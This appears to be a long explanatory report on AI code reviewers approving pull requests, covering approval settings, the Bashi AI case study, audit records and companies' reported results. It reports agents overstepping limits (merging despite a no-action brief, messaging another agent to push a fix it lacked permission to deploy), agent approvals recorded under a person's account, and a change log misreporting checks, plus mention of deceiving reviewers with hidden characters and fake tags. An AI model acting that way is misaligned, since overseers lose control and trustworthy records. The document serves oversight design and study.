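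GitHub may not treat other agents the same way. GitHub already bars a developer from approving a pull request that Claude's `/ship` command opened in her name. An agent that opens pull requests from its own bot account is harder to handle because GitHub may not link the bot to the engineer who gave it the task. The company can have its agents open pull requests in the engineer's name, or it can record the engineer in the pull request and require a check that fails if hers is the only approval.

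GitHub also treats Copilot like an outside contributor when its changes would trigger workflows, the GitHub Actions scripts that run a project's tests. By default, these workflows don't run until a person clicks a button. Administrators have been able to remove this step since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. GitHub warns that unreviewed code might then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

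This click is permission to run code, not approval to merge it, and the two are easy to confuse in a record of who did what. It also limits automation, because if the tests are required checks and wait for a click, a person must start them even when an AI may approve the change. A team should remove the click only if the workflows that run on pull requests hold no secrets and can't write to the repository. Otherwise it should keep the click and ask people to closely review any change to the workflow files.

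Three other settings determine what an AI reviewer's approval counts for:

- GitHub Actions approvals. An organization can stop these from counting, and one that requires human approval should.
- Copilot approvals. An administrator who turns these on for a repository should limit them to the low-risk folders.
- Automatic reviews. GitHub lets a ruleset request a Copilot review on every pull request, but Copilot reviews only once unless the administrator also selects "Review new pushes". Without that option, a change whose approval GitHub dismissed waits until somebody asks for another review. Pull requests opened by bots get automatic reviews only if the organization has allowed reviews for members without a Copilot license.

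Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. GitHub's list of the files it reads includes `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `REVIEW.md` and Copilot's own instruction files. A pull request that edits any of these files can affect its own review, which is another reason to require a person's approval for such edits.

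### The same rules on GitLab

On GitLab, a company can enforce approvals through merge request approval policies, which require Ultimate, GitLab's most expensive plan. The company keeps these policies in a separate security policy project, so developers who can change a product's code don't automatically get permission to change its approval rules.

According to GitLab's *Merge request approval policies*, a policy can require approvals from named users, groups or roles on every merge request, or only on those with certain scan results or software licenses. If one requirement lists two groups and calls for two approvals, both can come from the same group, so a company that wants one from each has to write two requirements. Roles must match exactly, so a rule that requires a developer's approval doesn't accept a maintainer's, even though maintainers have more permissions.

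The policy can also bar authors and anyone who committed code from approving, remove approvals after a new commit, and require approvers to log in again before they approve. A new login is better evidence that the approver was at the keyboard than a click in an open session. However, these conditions apply only to merge requests that violate the policy. If the policy concerns only scan results, a merge request with a clean scan is exempt from them, so a company that wants them everywhere should attach them to a rule that covers every merge request.

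Barring committers from approving leaves the same gap as GitHub's last-push option. If an agent commits from its own account, the engineer who prompted it isn't a committer, so she may still be eligible to approve.

GitLab requires approval by default when it can't evaluate a rule, for example because a scan is missing. Administrators can reverse this default, but that weakens the policy because changes can then get through when a scanner breaks. GitLab also doesn't verify that scan reports are authentic, so the policy is only as trustworthy as the process that produces the reports. In warn mode, GitLab shows what a policy would flag and lets developers proceed if they give a reason. This mode is useful for trying out a policy, but it also turns off the conditions on who may approve.

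### A three-tier policy as settings

The subscription company's policy let an AI reviewer approve Tier 1 changes, but required approval from an uninvolved engineer for Tier 2 and from the engineer responsible for the affected system for Tier 3. On GitHub, the company could use two rulesets for the default branch.

| Ruleset | Setting | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, with nobody on the bypass list | One required approval | Every change needs an approval; in Tier 1 it can be Copilot's |
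| Approvals | One approval from the engineers' team for all files except `docs/user-guide/` and `styles/` | A person approves everything outside Tier 1 |
| Approvals | One approval each from the login, payments, data and platform teams for their own files | The responsible team approves Tier 3 changes |
| Approvals | Dismiss approvals on new commits; require someone else to approve the last push | Approvals cover the code that merges |
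| Approvals | Only engineering leads may dismiss reviews | An agent can't clear a person's objection |
| Checks, with the on-call team allowed a standard bypass | Tests, code scan and tier check, each from a named app | Changes pass the tests, and the AI reader can raise the tier |
| Checks | Merge queue | Changes also pass together |

These teams contain only people. Every specialist also belongs to the engineers' team, so one approval from a specialist should satisfy both requirements on a Tier 3 change. The platform team covers deployment settings, workflow files, the code owner file and the instructions that agents and AI reviewers read.

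The tier check enforces the part of the policy that file patterns can't, in which an AI reader raises a change's tier after reading it. The check runs after every push and every review, gets the change's tier from the AI reader, and reports success only if the team for that tier has approved. If the model's supplier has an outage, the check reports nothing and GitHub holds the merge. The check can add a requirement but can't remove one, because the team approvals are in a different ruleset.

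For Tier 3, the check also looks for a section in the pull request that explains how to undo the change. It can't verify that the plan would work, so the approver still has to judge that.

In settings outside the rulesets, the administrator lets Copilot approve changes only in the two Tier 1 folders and stops approvals by GitHub Actions from counting. The administrator also keeps the requirement that a person click to start workflows on Copilot's changes, so someone still spends a few seconds on every documentation change that Copilot's agent writes. The company could drop this requirement once it has separated its test workflows from its secrets.

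An engineer who uses the on-call bypass to skip the checks at night also skips the AI reader, so a dangerous change outside the Tier 3 folders would need only an ordinary colleague's approval. Requiring the tier check even during a bypass would close this gap, but an outage at the model's supplier could then block an urgent fix.

The policy doesn't translate directly to GitLab, because GitLab's approval policies can't select changes by file path. The company could keep its user guide and stylesheets in a separate project outside the approval policy's scope. It could then require one approval from a group of engineers for every merge request to the main project, and use GitLab's code owner rules for the Tier 3 folders.

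### A test for each rule

An administrator can test the settings in a few hours by opening harmless pull requests in a copy of the repository that has the same rulesets, teams and apps.

| Test | Result if the rule holds |
|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in the user guide and get only Copilot's approval | The change merges after the checks pass |
| Add one line of source code to a similar pull request | The merge waits for an engineer |
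| Have an engineer ask Copilot for a source change and approve it herself | The merge waits for another engineer |
| Have an engineer from another team approve a login change | The merge waits for the login team |
| Push a harmless commit to an approved pull request | The approval disappears |
| Have someone outside the leads try to dismiss an objection | GitHub refuses |
| Turn off the tier check | The merge waits |
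| Have an administrator try to merge an unapproved change | GitHub refuses |
| Have an on-call engineer skip a failing test | The merge still needs its approvals, and the bypass appears in the audit record |

Pull requests can't test everything, so someone also has to inspect the membership of each team, the app behind each required check, the exempt accounts, and the list of people who can edit the rules. The company should repeat both the tests and the inspection whenever it adds a merge tool, changes its AI reviewer, or reorganizes its teams. A reorganization is easy to overlook because it can leave a required team with no members who know the code while every setting still looks correct.

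## Recording who made the decision

A rule can require approval from a particular team, but GitHub checks only that the approving account belongs to that team. A coding agent on an engineer's computer often works through the engineer's login. It can open a pull request, approve a colleague's and merge both, and GitHub attributes every step to the engineer. GitHub records the account, the commit and the time, but not whether the engineer or the agent made the decision.

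Even when automation has its own account, the record may not show who made the decision. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests involving coding agents in public repositories, mostly from mid-2025. An automated account carried out 54 of the merges. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change first, so the bot was probably carrying out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, and the logs don't show whether an engineer had turned on auto-merge or an agent had decided by itself.

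### Approvals at Bashi AI

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied the same problem at Bashi AI, the London startup where he is technical lead. Its software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos. Prospective clients asked how Bashi protects their documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. The audit's criterion for changes, CC8.1, doesn't require approval by a second person, but Bashi chose to use approval by someone other than the author as its evidence.

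Manji, one of three engineers on the team, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed his colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. All the sessions used his GitHub account, which had administrator rights. The other two engineers' agents used those engineers' accounts.

Manji matched GitHub's records of the 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 with saved transcripts of the agent sessions. He associated 657 of the pull requests with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, and he inferred that agents were involved in the other 428 because they came from his account. In the transcripts, an agent session opened 330 of the 342 unmarked pull requests he could check, which supports the inference.

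From 3 October, Bashi enforced its approval rule without interruption. Excluding dependency bot updates, 263 changes merged into the main branch after that date, each with an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), an agent session had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried agent markers. In those cases, GitHub showed one engineer approving another's work, although an agent had helped write the change and an agent had submitted the approval.

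For some of those 71 changes, Manji made the decision and a session passed it on, and for others he left the decision to a session that he had told to review critically. He kept no record of which was which, so he can't separate them. The other 192 merges rested on approvals from the engineers' accounts. Agents may have submitted some of those too, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers to check.

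Bashi could have kept an accurate record by having Manji approve the changes himself. The 71 merges took place over ten working days, so at ten minutes each, this would have taken Manji a little over an hour a day. Alternatively, Bashi could have given the reviewing session its own account, described its approvals as AI approvals in the written control, and asked the auditor to accept them. Either would have been better than recording AI approvals under a person's name.

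The study covers one company and one repository, and the period of uninterrupted enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents he was studying, chose which incidents to record, and used AI to help analyze the data and write the paper. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so he had none from before 14 September. No auditor has assessed his evidence. One company is enough to show that GitHub can record an agent's approval and a person's in exactly the same way, but not how common this is at other companies.

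### Testing each merge against the records

Manji also tested whether the approval rule had worked, using GitHub's records instead of trusting its settings. For each merged pull request, the test has three steps:

1. Find the last commit on the pull request before it merged.
2. Look for an approval of that exact commit from an account other than the author's. It must come before the merge, and neither a dismissal nor a later review by the same person may have replaced it.
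3. Find the latest run of the required check on that commit that started before the merge. It must also have finished and passed before the merge.

By default, GitHub's API returns only the latest attempt at a check, so a check that failed before the merge and passed on a rerun afterwards would appear only as passed. The test therefore fetches every attempt.

| Period in 2026 | Merges, excluding dependency bots | Passed the test |
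|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

Most failures in the setup period had a simple cause. Administrators could still merge without an approval, and 264 changes had none beforehand.

In the transition period, sessions with administrator rights suspended the rule while some changes merged, mostly during a recorded emergency security fix. Of the 18 merges that failed the test, 14 got an approval afterwards and the other four never did. Four merges also went through without a passing check because the merge script had read the pull request's overall status instead of the required check, and Bashi's change log recorded them as passing. A log that depends on the agents' own tools can repeat their mistakes, so an auditor should check it against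 the platform's records.

The six failures after 3 October came from a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each builds on the one below. Agents had split a redesign into eight pull requests, and only the lowest was due to merge into the main branch. An engineer approved all eight. A session then merged each of the upper seven into the one below it, all within 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below, so six were merged with approvals for an older version, before tests on the new version had started. Bashi's rules covered only the main and production branches, so they did not block these merges.

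When the combined change of 1,325 lines was ready for the main branch, GitHub dismissed the old approval and the engineer approved the change again. Bashi's control had worked as designed, but the history shows seven merges by the technical lead, six of which relied on out-of-date approvals. A team that works this way should state in its policy that only the approval of the combined change counts.

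Testing all 786 pull requests takes about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could run the test every week. It would catch merges that bypassed the settings, but not approvals like the 71, which all passed the test.

### Approvals with conditions

On 16 October, one of Bashi's engineers approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". Each first needed a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through Manji's account without the fixes. The engineer later opened a separate pull request with the fix for one of them.

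GitHub counts an approval regardless of what the reviewer writes in the comment, and a script that merges approved changes may never read the comment. Reviewers whose approval depends on a condition should request changes instead, which blocks the merge.

### What the engineers said they read

Manji asked the two engineers privately how far they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests. On a five-point scale, one answered 3 and the other 4. The one who answered 3 said, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." This engineer has agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and the final text and decides whether to approve. Approving again after a branch update that didn't change the diff took "close to zero effort".

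Both engineers were also unsure whether a colleague or an agent session had prepared the pull requests they reviewed. When asked if they knew, they answered 2 and 3 out of five.

The two reviewers agreed that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One found a test that had passed in the automated checks but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's computer. The other gave boundary values as an example and saw little benefit in reading the diff alone, "like a model would".

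Two people's answers to their own manager are weak evidence about engineers in general. But they show how much work can go into a single approval, and GitHub records none of that work.

### Why author markers are unreliable

Agents that mark their work usually do so with a "Co-authored-by" line in the commit message. Some agents add a "Generated by" line, and a few appear as the commit's author, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), which warns that others leave no marker.

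At Bashi, only some sessions added co-author lines, and the engineers marked their agent-assisted work inconsistently. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports on a mathematics project in which language-model sessions made all 2,778 commits, but only 788 (28.4%) carried an agent's account name or a co-author line. In the project's early phase, the sessions used the computer's default Git login and added no markers.

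A marker can also be wrong. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes, treats every marker as a declaration rather than verified authorship, because the text of a commit message does not prove who wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that some agents quote other agents' text, including their markers, so a program that searches only the text can identify the wrong agent.

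Copilot's cloud agent leaves better evidence. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Copilot appears as the author of every commit it makes, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. The commit message links to the session log, and GitHub shows the commits as signed and verified. The product that runs the agent creates the attribution, so the engineer doesn't have to remember to add it.

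A marker is reasonable evidence that an agent took part in a change, but a missing marker is weak evidence that none did. A policy that requires stricter review only for marked changes would miss many agent-written ones and give engineers a reason to leave the marker out. It is safer to treat every change as possibly agent-written and base the approval rule on the risk of the change.

### What an auditor can learn from GitHub

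Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to test changes that reached production. Of the 71 merges that relied on an agent-submitted approval, 43 had reached production by 16 October, and he thinks an auditor would assume the technical lead gave those approvals. He proposes disclosing these merges in the system description that the auditor examines. Bashi should do this, since the description would otherwise mislead the clients who read the SOC 2 report.

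The table adapts his list of auditors' questions and adds what GitHub's audit log can contribute.

| Auditor's question | What GitHub records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The account, the time and the approved commit | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Did the approved version merge? | The approved commit and the last commit before the merge | How closely anyone read a combined change |
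| Did the tests pass first? | When the required check started and finished, and its result | What the check tested at the time |
| Did anyone skip or change the rules? | Current settings, and recent changes and overrides in the audit log | Older changes, unless the company saved them |
| Who merged the change? | The account | Whether a person, script or agent acted, and on whose instruction |

The audit log separately records what accounts did and can fill some of these gaps. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains that for actions outside the website, the log includes the type of login and a fingerprint of the token, the credential a program uses in place of a password. At Bashi, the sessions submitted approvals through a command-line tool and GitHub's interface for programs, so the log would presumably have shown that the approvals didn't come from the website.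 Bashi's GitHub plan didn't give Manji access to the log through that interface.

Token data shows how someone logged in, not who made the decision. An engineer who approves from the command line uses a token, while an agent that controls a browser where she is signed in may leave no token data. A company can make the data more useful by asking people to approve only on the website and then searching for approvals from their accounts that used a token.

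Copilot's log is more explicit. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes fields that mark the actor as an agent, identify the session and name the person who started it.

GitHub says the organization's audit log also has entries for turning off branch protection, changing the number of required approvals and overriding a requirement. Without the audit log, Manji had to reconstruct these changes from transcripts and a change log that agents had helped to write.

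GitHub doesn't keep its audit log long enough for many audits. It keeps most events for 180 days and Git events, which include pushes of code, for seven days, according to *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*. If an audit covers a full year, the company has to export the log regularly. GitHub says only owners can open an organization's log. In a small company the agents may use an owner's account, so the export should go somewhere that account can't edit.

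### A procedure for recording decisions

Manji's recommendations are mostly proposals that Bashi had not yet tried. Three days after the study ended, agents were still acting through his account. The procedure below builds on his list.

1. **Give agents their own accounts.** On GitHub, an app can act as itself or on behalf of a user. GitHub attributes the second kind of action to the user, so agents should use the first. Separate accounts for writing, reviewing and merging also show which job an agent was doing. Each pull request should also name the engineer who gave the agent its task.

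2. **Keep approvers' credentials away from agents.** An agent that runs on an engineer's computer may pick up her login automatically, so she should set up her command-line tools to use the agent's account and approve changes herself on the website. Agents' accounts should have no administrator rights. Written instructions aren't enough. In August, one of Bashi's agents merged two pull requests after Manji's brief had told it to do research and take no action. Separate accounts aren't enough either, because GitHub's permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews. The branch still needs a rule that counts only people's approvals.

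3. **Keep the decision where agents can't write it.** *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent often records its own approvals and that by default nothing else records what it did. It gives more weight to a record from an independent system that the agent can't control. Once agents can't use people's accounts, GitHub's record of a person's approval meets this standard. If people give their approval in a chat and an agent submits it, the company needs another record, such as a page where the person signs in and confirms the exact commit.

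4. **Say what a person's approval means.** One of Bashi's engineers meant that he or she had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change. An auditor might assume that the same approval meant a full reading. The policy should define the approval for each risk tier, and the approver should write a sentence about what she checked. For the shortened login timeout in the earlier example, this might be "Compared the new limit with last month's sign-in times; did not read the tests." Such a note takes seconds to write and tells a later reader much more than the approval alone.

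5. **Save the agents' session logs.** *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a signed statement that identifies the agent, its model and its outcome and links to the ordered session logs. The signature lets an auditor detect later changes to the statement, but it doesn't prove that a person made the decision. The logs help to explain why an agent did something, so they should supplement the approver's record.

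6. **Check the merges.** Run Manji's test every week, with separate results for each branch, and look into every failure. He suggests that somebody other than the person directing the agents should rerun it.

The procedure is harder to follow on a small team, where the person who directs most of the agents may also be the only one qualified to approve some changes. Such a team could let an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes, as long as the approvals appear under the AI's own account.

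## Testing an approval policy and reading reported results

Good records show which changes an AI reviewer approved, but not whether it should have approved them. A company can partly test this before AI approvals take effect. It can then extend the policy in small steps, keep checking a share of what the AI approves, and decide in advance what would make it stop. Several companies have published results from some of these steps, but their figures are weaker evidence than they first appear.

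### Measuring human review first

A company can't tell whether AI approval is worse than human approval unless it knows how its human approval performs. Vercel, a web hosting company, measured its human approval before changing the approval rule for its largest monorepo, a single repository that holds several products. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, changes took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. People approved over half of them without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. The revert rate was 1.7%.

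The company should also measure the class of changes that the AI will approve. Vercel's 1.7% covers both login code and stylesheets, so it is too lenient a standard for stylesheets.

### Observe-only mode

According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic advises teams to start with a single repository in observe-only mode, where the AI's decisions don't yet count, and to set a monthly spending limit.

Vercel's first phase was also observe-only. The company spent about three weeks rewriting the instructions for its AI classifier until the ratings matched the company's view of which changes were risky. In the second phase, the classifier explained each rating in a comment with a link marked "Incorrect?", and Vercel added confirmed mistakes to its test set. The approvals did not count until the third phase.

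The most useful comparison is between the AI's approvals and human reviewers' objections. Suppose the AI would have approved 600 of 1,000 changes, and human reviewers asked for corrections to 15 of those 600. Somebody should read all 15 and decide whether each objection reflected taste or a fault the AI had missed. The 400 changes that the AI would have sent to a person matter less, because the worst outcome for them is an unnecessary review.

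The overall rate of agreement between the AI and human reviewers is a poor measure. If people approve 97 of every 100 changes, a program that approves everything will agree with them 97% of the time. Reviewers may also follow the AI's verdict if they see it first, so for at least some of the changes they should record their own decision before seeing it.

### Tests with known faults

Testing the AI reviewer on past incidents can reveal faults that a comparison with human reviewers can't, namely those that both miss, because the company already knows which change caused each incident. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Anthropic's Cat Wu says her team adds the pull requests behind its incidents to a test set, so that later versions of the AI reviewer don't do worse on them. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), describes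 a stricter rule, under which the team drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that doesn't raise its score.

Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, written by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, reports that Anthropic's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, because the checks in place at the time missed all of these bugs. But past incidents don't include the bugs that human reviewers caught, and a company that wants to replace human review also needs to know how many of those the AI would have caught. It can measure this by finding old pull requests in which a reviewer spotted a real bug and running the AI on the version before the fix.

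The company should also try to deceive the AI. Clinton says Anthropic's security team tries to insert malicious changes when it tests a new AI reviewer. Before every release, Vercel attacks its classifier with invisible characters, fake tags and misleading code comments, and the classifier has to resist all three. That is a small set of attacks, and Vercel cites research in which attackers got past 12 published defenses at least 71% of the time. Vercel therefore also limits what a deceived classifier can do. The classifier can only rate a change, and changes from first-time contributors never get automatic approval.

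When a supplier replaces the model behind an AI reviewer, the company should go back to observe-only mode until it has rerun its tests and looked at any new disagreements. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigates incidents but has no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to push a fix, which a human reviewer stopped from going out. A test set built from old pull requests wouldn't have predicted this behavior.

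### Counting approvals and sampling them

The first AI approvals that count should cover only the lowest risk tier in one repository. Wu says the Claude Code team started with human review of everything and took more than six months to reach its current arrangement. It released groups of files from human review once the AI reviewer was "catching 100% of the issues there", a figure that can only cover issues somebody knew about. As of July 2026, code owners still reviewed critical changes themselves. Vercel and Intercom, a customer-service software company, let engineers ask for a human review of any change, which takes little effort and lets them act on doubts.

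After the merge, people should read some of the changes the AI approved. Mirage reads all of them every week, which becomes difficult as the number grows. Clinton says Anthropic's reviewers read a risk-weighted sample, checking a larger share of the riskier approvals. This finds more faults for the same effort, but it distorts the estimate of the overall fault rate unless the company corrects for the weighting.

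For example, suppose an AI approves 1,000 changes, of which 100 are somewhat risky and 900 are routine. People read 50 of the risky changes and find two faults, and read 45 of the routine ones and find one. The sample's fault rate is 3 in 95, or 3.2%. But scaling each group's result up to its full size gives about 4 faults among the risky changes and 20 among the routine ones, or 2.4% overall. Most of the estimated faults are in the routine group, and that estimate is based on only one fault, so the company should read more routine changes before it trusts the 2.4% figure.

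A different model can help choose which changes people read. paddo had models from other companies review changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of the 51 reviews found a serious bug. Claude checked the findings and rejected about a quarter as wrong. paddo calls the numbers rough. The serious bugs were in only about 10 changes, one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. Even so, reviewers' time is better spent on changes that another model flags than on changes picked at random, provided the company also reviews a random sample to estimate the fault rate.

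### Conditions for withdrawing AI approval

A company should write down what would end a trial before starting it, because people who have spent months on a new system tend to find reasons to keep it. Vercel planned to stop its trial if the repository's revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the normal rate), if rollbacks of deployed versions passed 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against the experiment.

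The first condition was lax. At 400 changes a week, Vercel would normally revert about 7, and the limit would allow about 20. AI approvals could have caused about 13 extra reverts a week without ending the trial. When Vercel judged the results, it also applied a 1% limit to the low-risk changes alone, which is a more useful kind of condition.

For the subscription company whose policy lets an AI approve user documentation and stylesheets, the conditions might look like this:

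| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An AI-approved change exposes customer data or stops payments | Turn AI approval off immediately and reread the recent approvals |
| The company reverts four or more of the last 300 AI-approved changes | Return to observe-only mode |
| The sample finds a serious fault two weeks in a row | Return that type of change to human approval |
| The supplier replaces the model | Return to observe-only mode and rerun the tests |
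| Nobody reads the sample for two weeks | Turn AI approval off until somebody does |

The limit of four reverts is set for a company that normally reverts 0.4% of such changes. At that rate, a batch of 300 would reach the limit by chance about 3% of the time. If the true revert rate rose to 2%, a batch would reach it about 85% of the time. An on-call engineer should be able to turn AI approval off without a meeting, and the team needs enough reviewers to handle the queue when that happens.

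### Four companies' rules and results

Vercel's classifier, which runs on Google's Gemini, rates each change as high or low risk from its diff, title and description. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure should get a high rating and go to a person. Changes to 100 or more files, or to paths with code owners, also go to a person. The agent approves the rest. The rating estimates how much harm a change could do, and approval doesn't depend on a search for bugs. The classifier rated 92% of security changes as high-risk and about 8% as low, although the code owner rule may have sent some of that 8% to a person. If the classifier finds no evidence of risk, it chooses low, whereas a more cautious design would send unclear cases to a person.

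Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes an approver that does look for bugs. Separate agents check, among other things, a change's description, its safety and logic, and whether the code matches the description. The approver rejects large changes and asks the author to split them. It once flagged a one-line edit to interface text. The engineers assumed the flag was a mistake until they found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. Intercom consulted its auditors, Schellman, before expanding the system.

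Customer.io, which makes messaging software, rates a change's complexity by its size and the number of components it touches, then raises the rating if the change affects a sensitive area such as permissions. Bates writes in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that tests and rollback plans increase the AI's confidence but never lower the complexity rating. The largest changes go to a person no matter how good their tests are.

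The Claude Code team's three tiers require zero, one or two human approvals, depending on risk. According to Wang, the team tracks how long changes wait for a person and how many human approvals and comments they get. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because a rise in those would mean people are spending the saved review time on repairs.

| Team | Approved without a person | Reported speed | Reported safety |
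|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, one repository | 58% of changes | Average merge time fell from 29 to 10.9 hours | No reverts among 671 changes |
| Intercom | 19.2% of changes | In the pilot, approvals at the 75th percentile came 6–16 times faster | No reverts in a pilot of over 100 changes |
| Customer.io | Over 60% of changes | Median merge time of 33 minutes, against 3.5 hours before | No production incidents in over 500 changes |
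| Claude Code team | Low-risk changes; no share published | Merges more than doubled from June to September 2026 | Share reverted fell by more than 40% |

### Easier changes and uneven comparisons

On each of these teams, as in Meta's RADAR system, the AI gets the changes rated safest under the policy. A good sorting rule would produce a low failure rate among those changes even if the AI approved them all.

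Vercel comes closest to a fair comparison because it looks only at low-risk changes. It reverted none of the 671 that skipped human review and 2 of the 513 that a person still reviewed. But engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have chosen the ones they were unsure about. Two reverts are also too few to show a difference, since both would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time if the groups were equally safe. Vercel correctly says that skipping review made no measurable difference, but a comparison this small could have detected only a large one. Reviewers left no comments on 70% of the changes they checked.

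The 671 changes were 57% of the low-risk changes, so they must have been a smaller share of all changes. The headline figure of 58% of all changes presumably comes from a later period.

Intercom's revert rates compare changes by who wrote them, not who approved them. It reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones, and 0.22% against 2.00% on the frontend. The AI-written group includes changes that a person approved. Intercom also says that agents now drive over 93% of its pull requests. If these figures come from the same period, the human-written changes are a small remainder and may include work that agents couldn't do. To judge AI approval, Intercom would have to compare AI-approved changes with similar human-approved ones. Its 35% drop in downtime from breaking changes doesn't isolate the effect of AI approval either, since it happened during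 a nine-month drive to double the whole department's output.

Customer.io compares the merge time of AI-approved changes with that of all changes before the system existed. Routine changes probably merged faster than average even then. High-risk changes now take about a day to get approval, and Bates doesn't give a new median for all changes.

The evidence on speed is still fairly convincing, because Vercel's average covers the whole repository. Its reviewers also had just over 5 changes a week to read, down from 13, and large high-risk changes got a first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, though some of these concerns may have been prompted by a warning that Vercel's agent had begun posting on each high-risk change. The share of hasty approvals barely fell, from 12.4% to 11.9%. I find these figures more encouraging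 than the revert count, because they suggest that taking easy changes away from people helps them review the hard ones.

### What zero failures can show

Customer.io had no incidents in 500 changes, but with 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% per change. If each change has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of seeing none in n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 0.6% and n is 500. The rule of three approximates the 95% upper limit as 3 divided by n after n changes with no incidents.

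| Changes with no failures | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 671 | 0.45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Vercel reports an upper limit of 0.6% for its 671 changes because it used a slightly more cautious method. At Customer.io's pace of about 2,000 AI approvals a year, a 0.6% rate would mean about 12 incidents.

Human approval could easily have produced the same clean record. In the Meta data that Abreu and colleagues used to train their risk model, about 0.23% of all diffs caused a serious incident. At that rate, 500 changes would pass without an incident about 31% of the time, and a set of safer changes would do so more often. Intercom's pilot is even weaker evidence. At the company's usual 0.53% revert rate for AI-written backend code, 100 changes would produce no reverts more often than not.

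The calculation also assumes that every failure has already been found, but a change that merged yesterday has had little time to fail. Companies count different things as failures, and a fault that engineers simply fix is neither an incident nor a revert. Vercel at least traced each rolled-back deployment to the change that triggered it. The only one that had caused an incident came from a change that the classifier had rated high-risk and a person had then approved. Vercel counts this in the classifier's favor, which is reasonable for its risk rating, but the classifier hadn't found the fault either.

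### Anthropic's doubled merges

The Claude Code team's result is harder to interpret than the others because several things changed at once. Between June and September, the team used newer models, better tests, AI reviews before and after opening a pull request, and staged releases. Any of these could have lowered the revert rate, and ITPro quotes Anthropic describing Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process". Anthropic doesn't report separate results for AI-approved changes.

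A drop in the share of changes reverted doesn't necessarily mean fewer reverts. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before. Splitting the same work into smaller pull requests can also lower the share. As @IT notes, the team can also switch off a faulty feature with its flag. A team that does this more often will record fewer reverts for the same number of faults. In June, before these figures came out, Anthropic's engineering director for Claude Code warned other managers not to "confuse throughput with success".

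The October post also described a failure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of automated review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. A revert rate wouldn't have shown this problem, so a team should also count review rounds and their cost during observe-only mode.

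All four companies report on themselves, and a company whose trial went badly has little reason to write about it. Vercel and Anthropic also sell AI tools for developers. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, gives a less flattering account in *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. Its merges on peak weekdays roughly doubled as AI came to write most of its new code, and incidents grew about in proportion. The report is more about AI-written code than AI approval, but it shows that a team that merges more will have more failures even if its failure rate stays the same.

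### An independent study of review agents

Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, a paper for the MSR conference on mining software repositories. They used AIDev, the same collection of public pull requests that Duma and colleagues used, and looked at those that had review comments but no formal decision.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
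|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only review agents | 281 | 45.20% | 34.88% | 19.93% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.37% | 21.60% | 10.03% |

They then searched the agents' comments on the 98 closed pull requests for words about serious problems, such as crashes, security holes and design problems. In 60.2% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments contained such words. Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that noisy comments contribute to pull requests being abandoned and that agents should assist human reviewers rather than replace them.

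The study is independent of companies that sell AI reviewers, but it doesn't show whether AI should be allowed to approve changes. None of the agents approved anything. A lower merge rate could mean that they discouraged good changes, stopped bad ones, or commented on pull requests that no maintainer cared about, which would have stayed unmerged however good the review was. The paper includes a warning that correlation doesn't imply causation. The study also measured noise only in the closed pull requests, so it can't show that the merged ones had better comments. GitHub's security scanning bot, which isn't a general reviewer, accounted for 36 of the 98 closed pull requests, more than any other bot.

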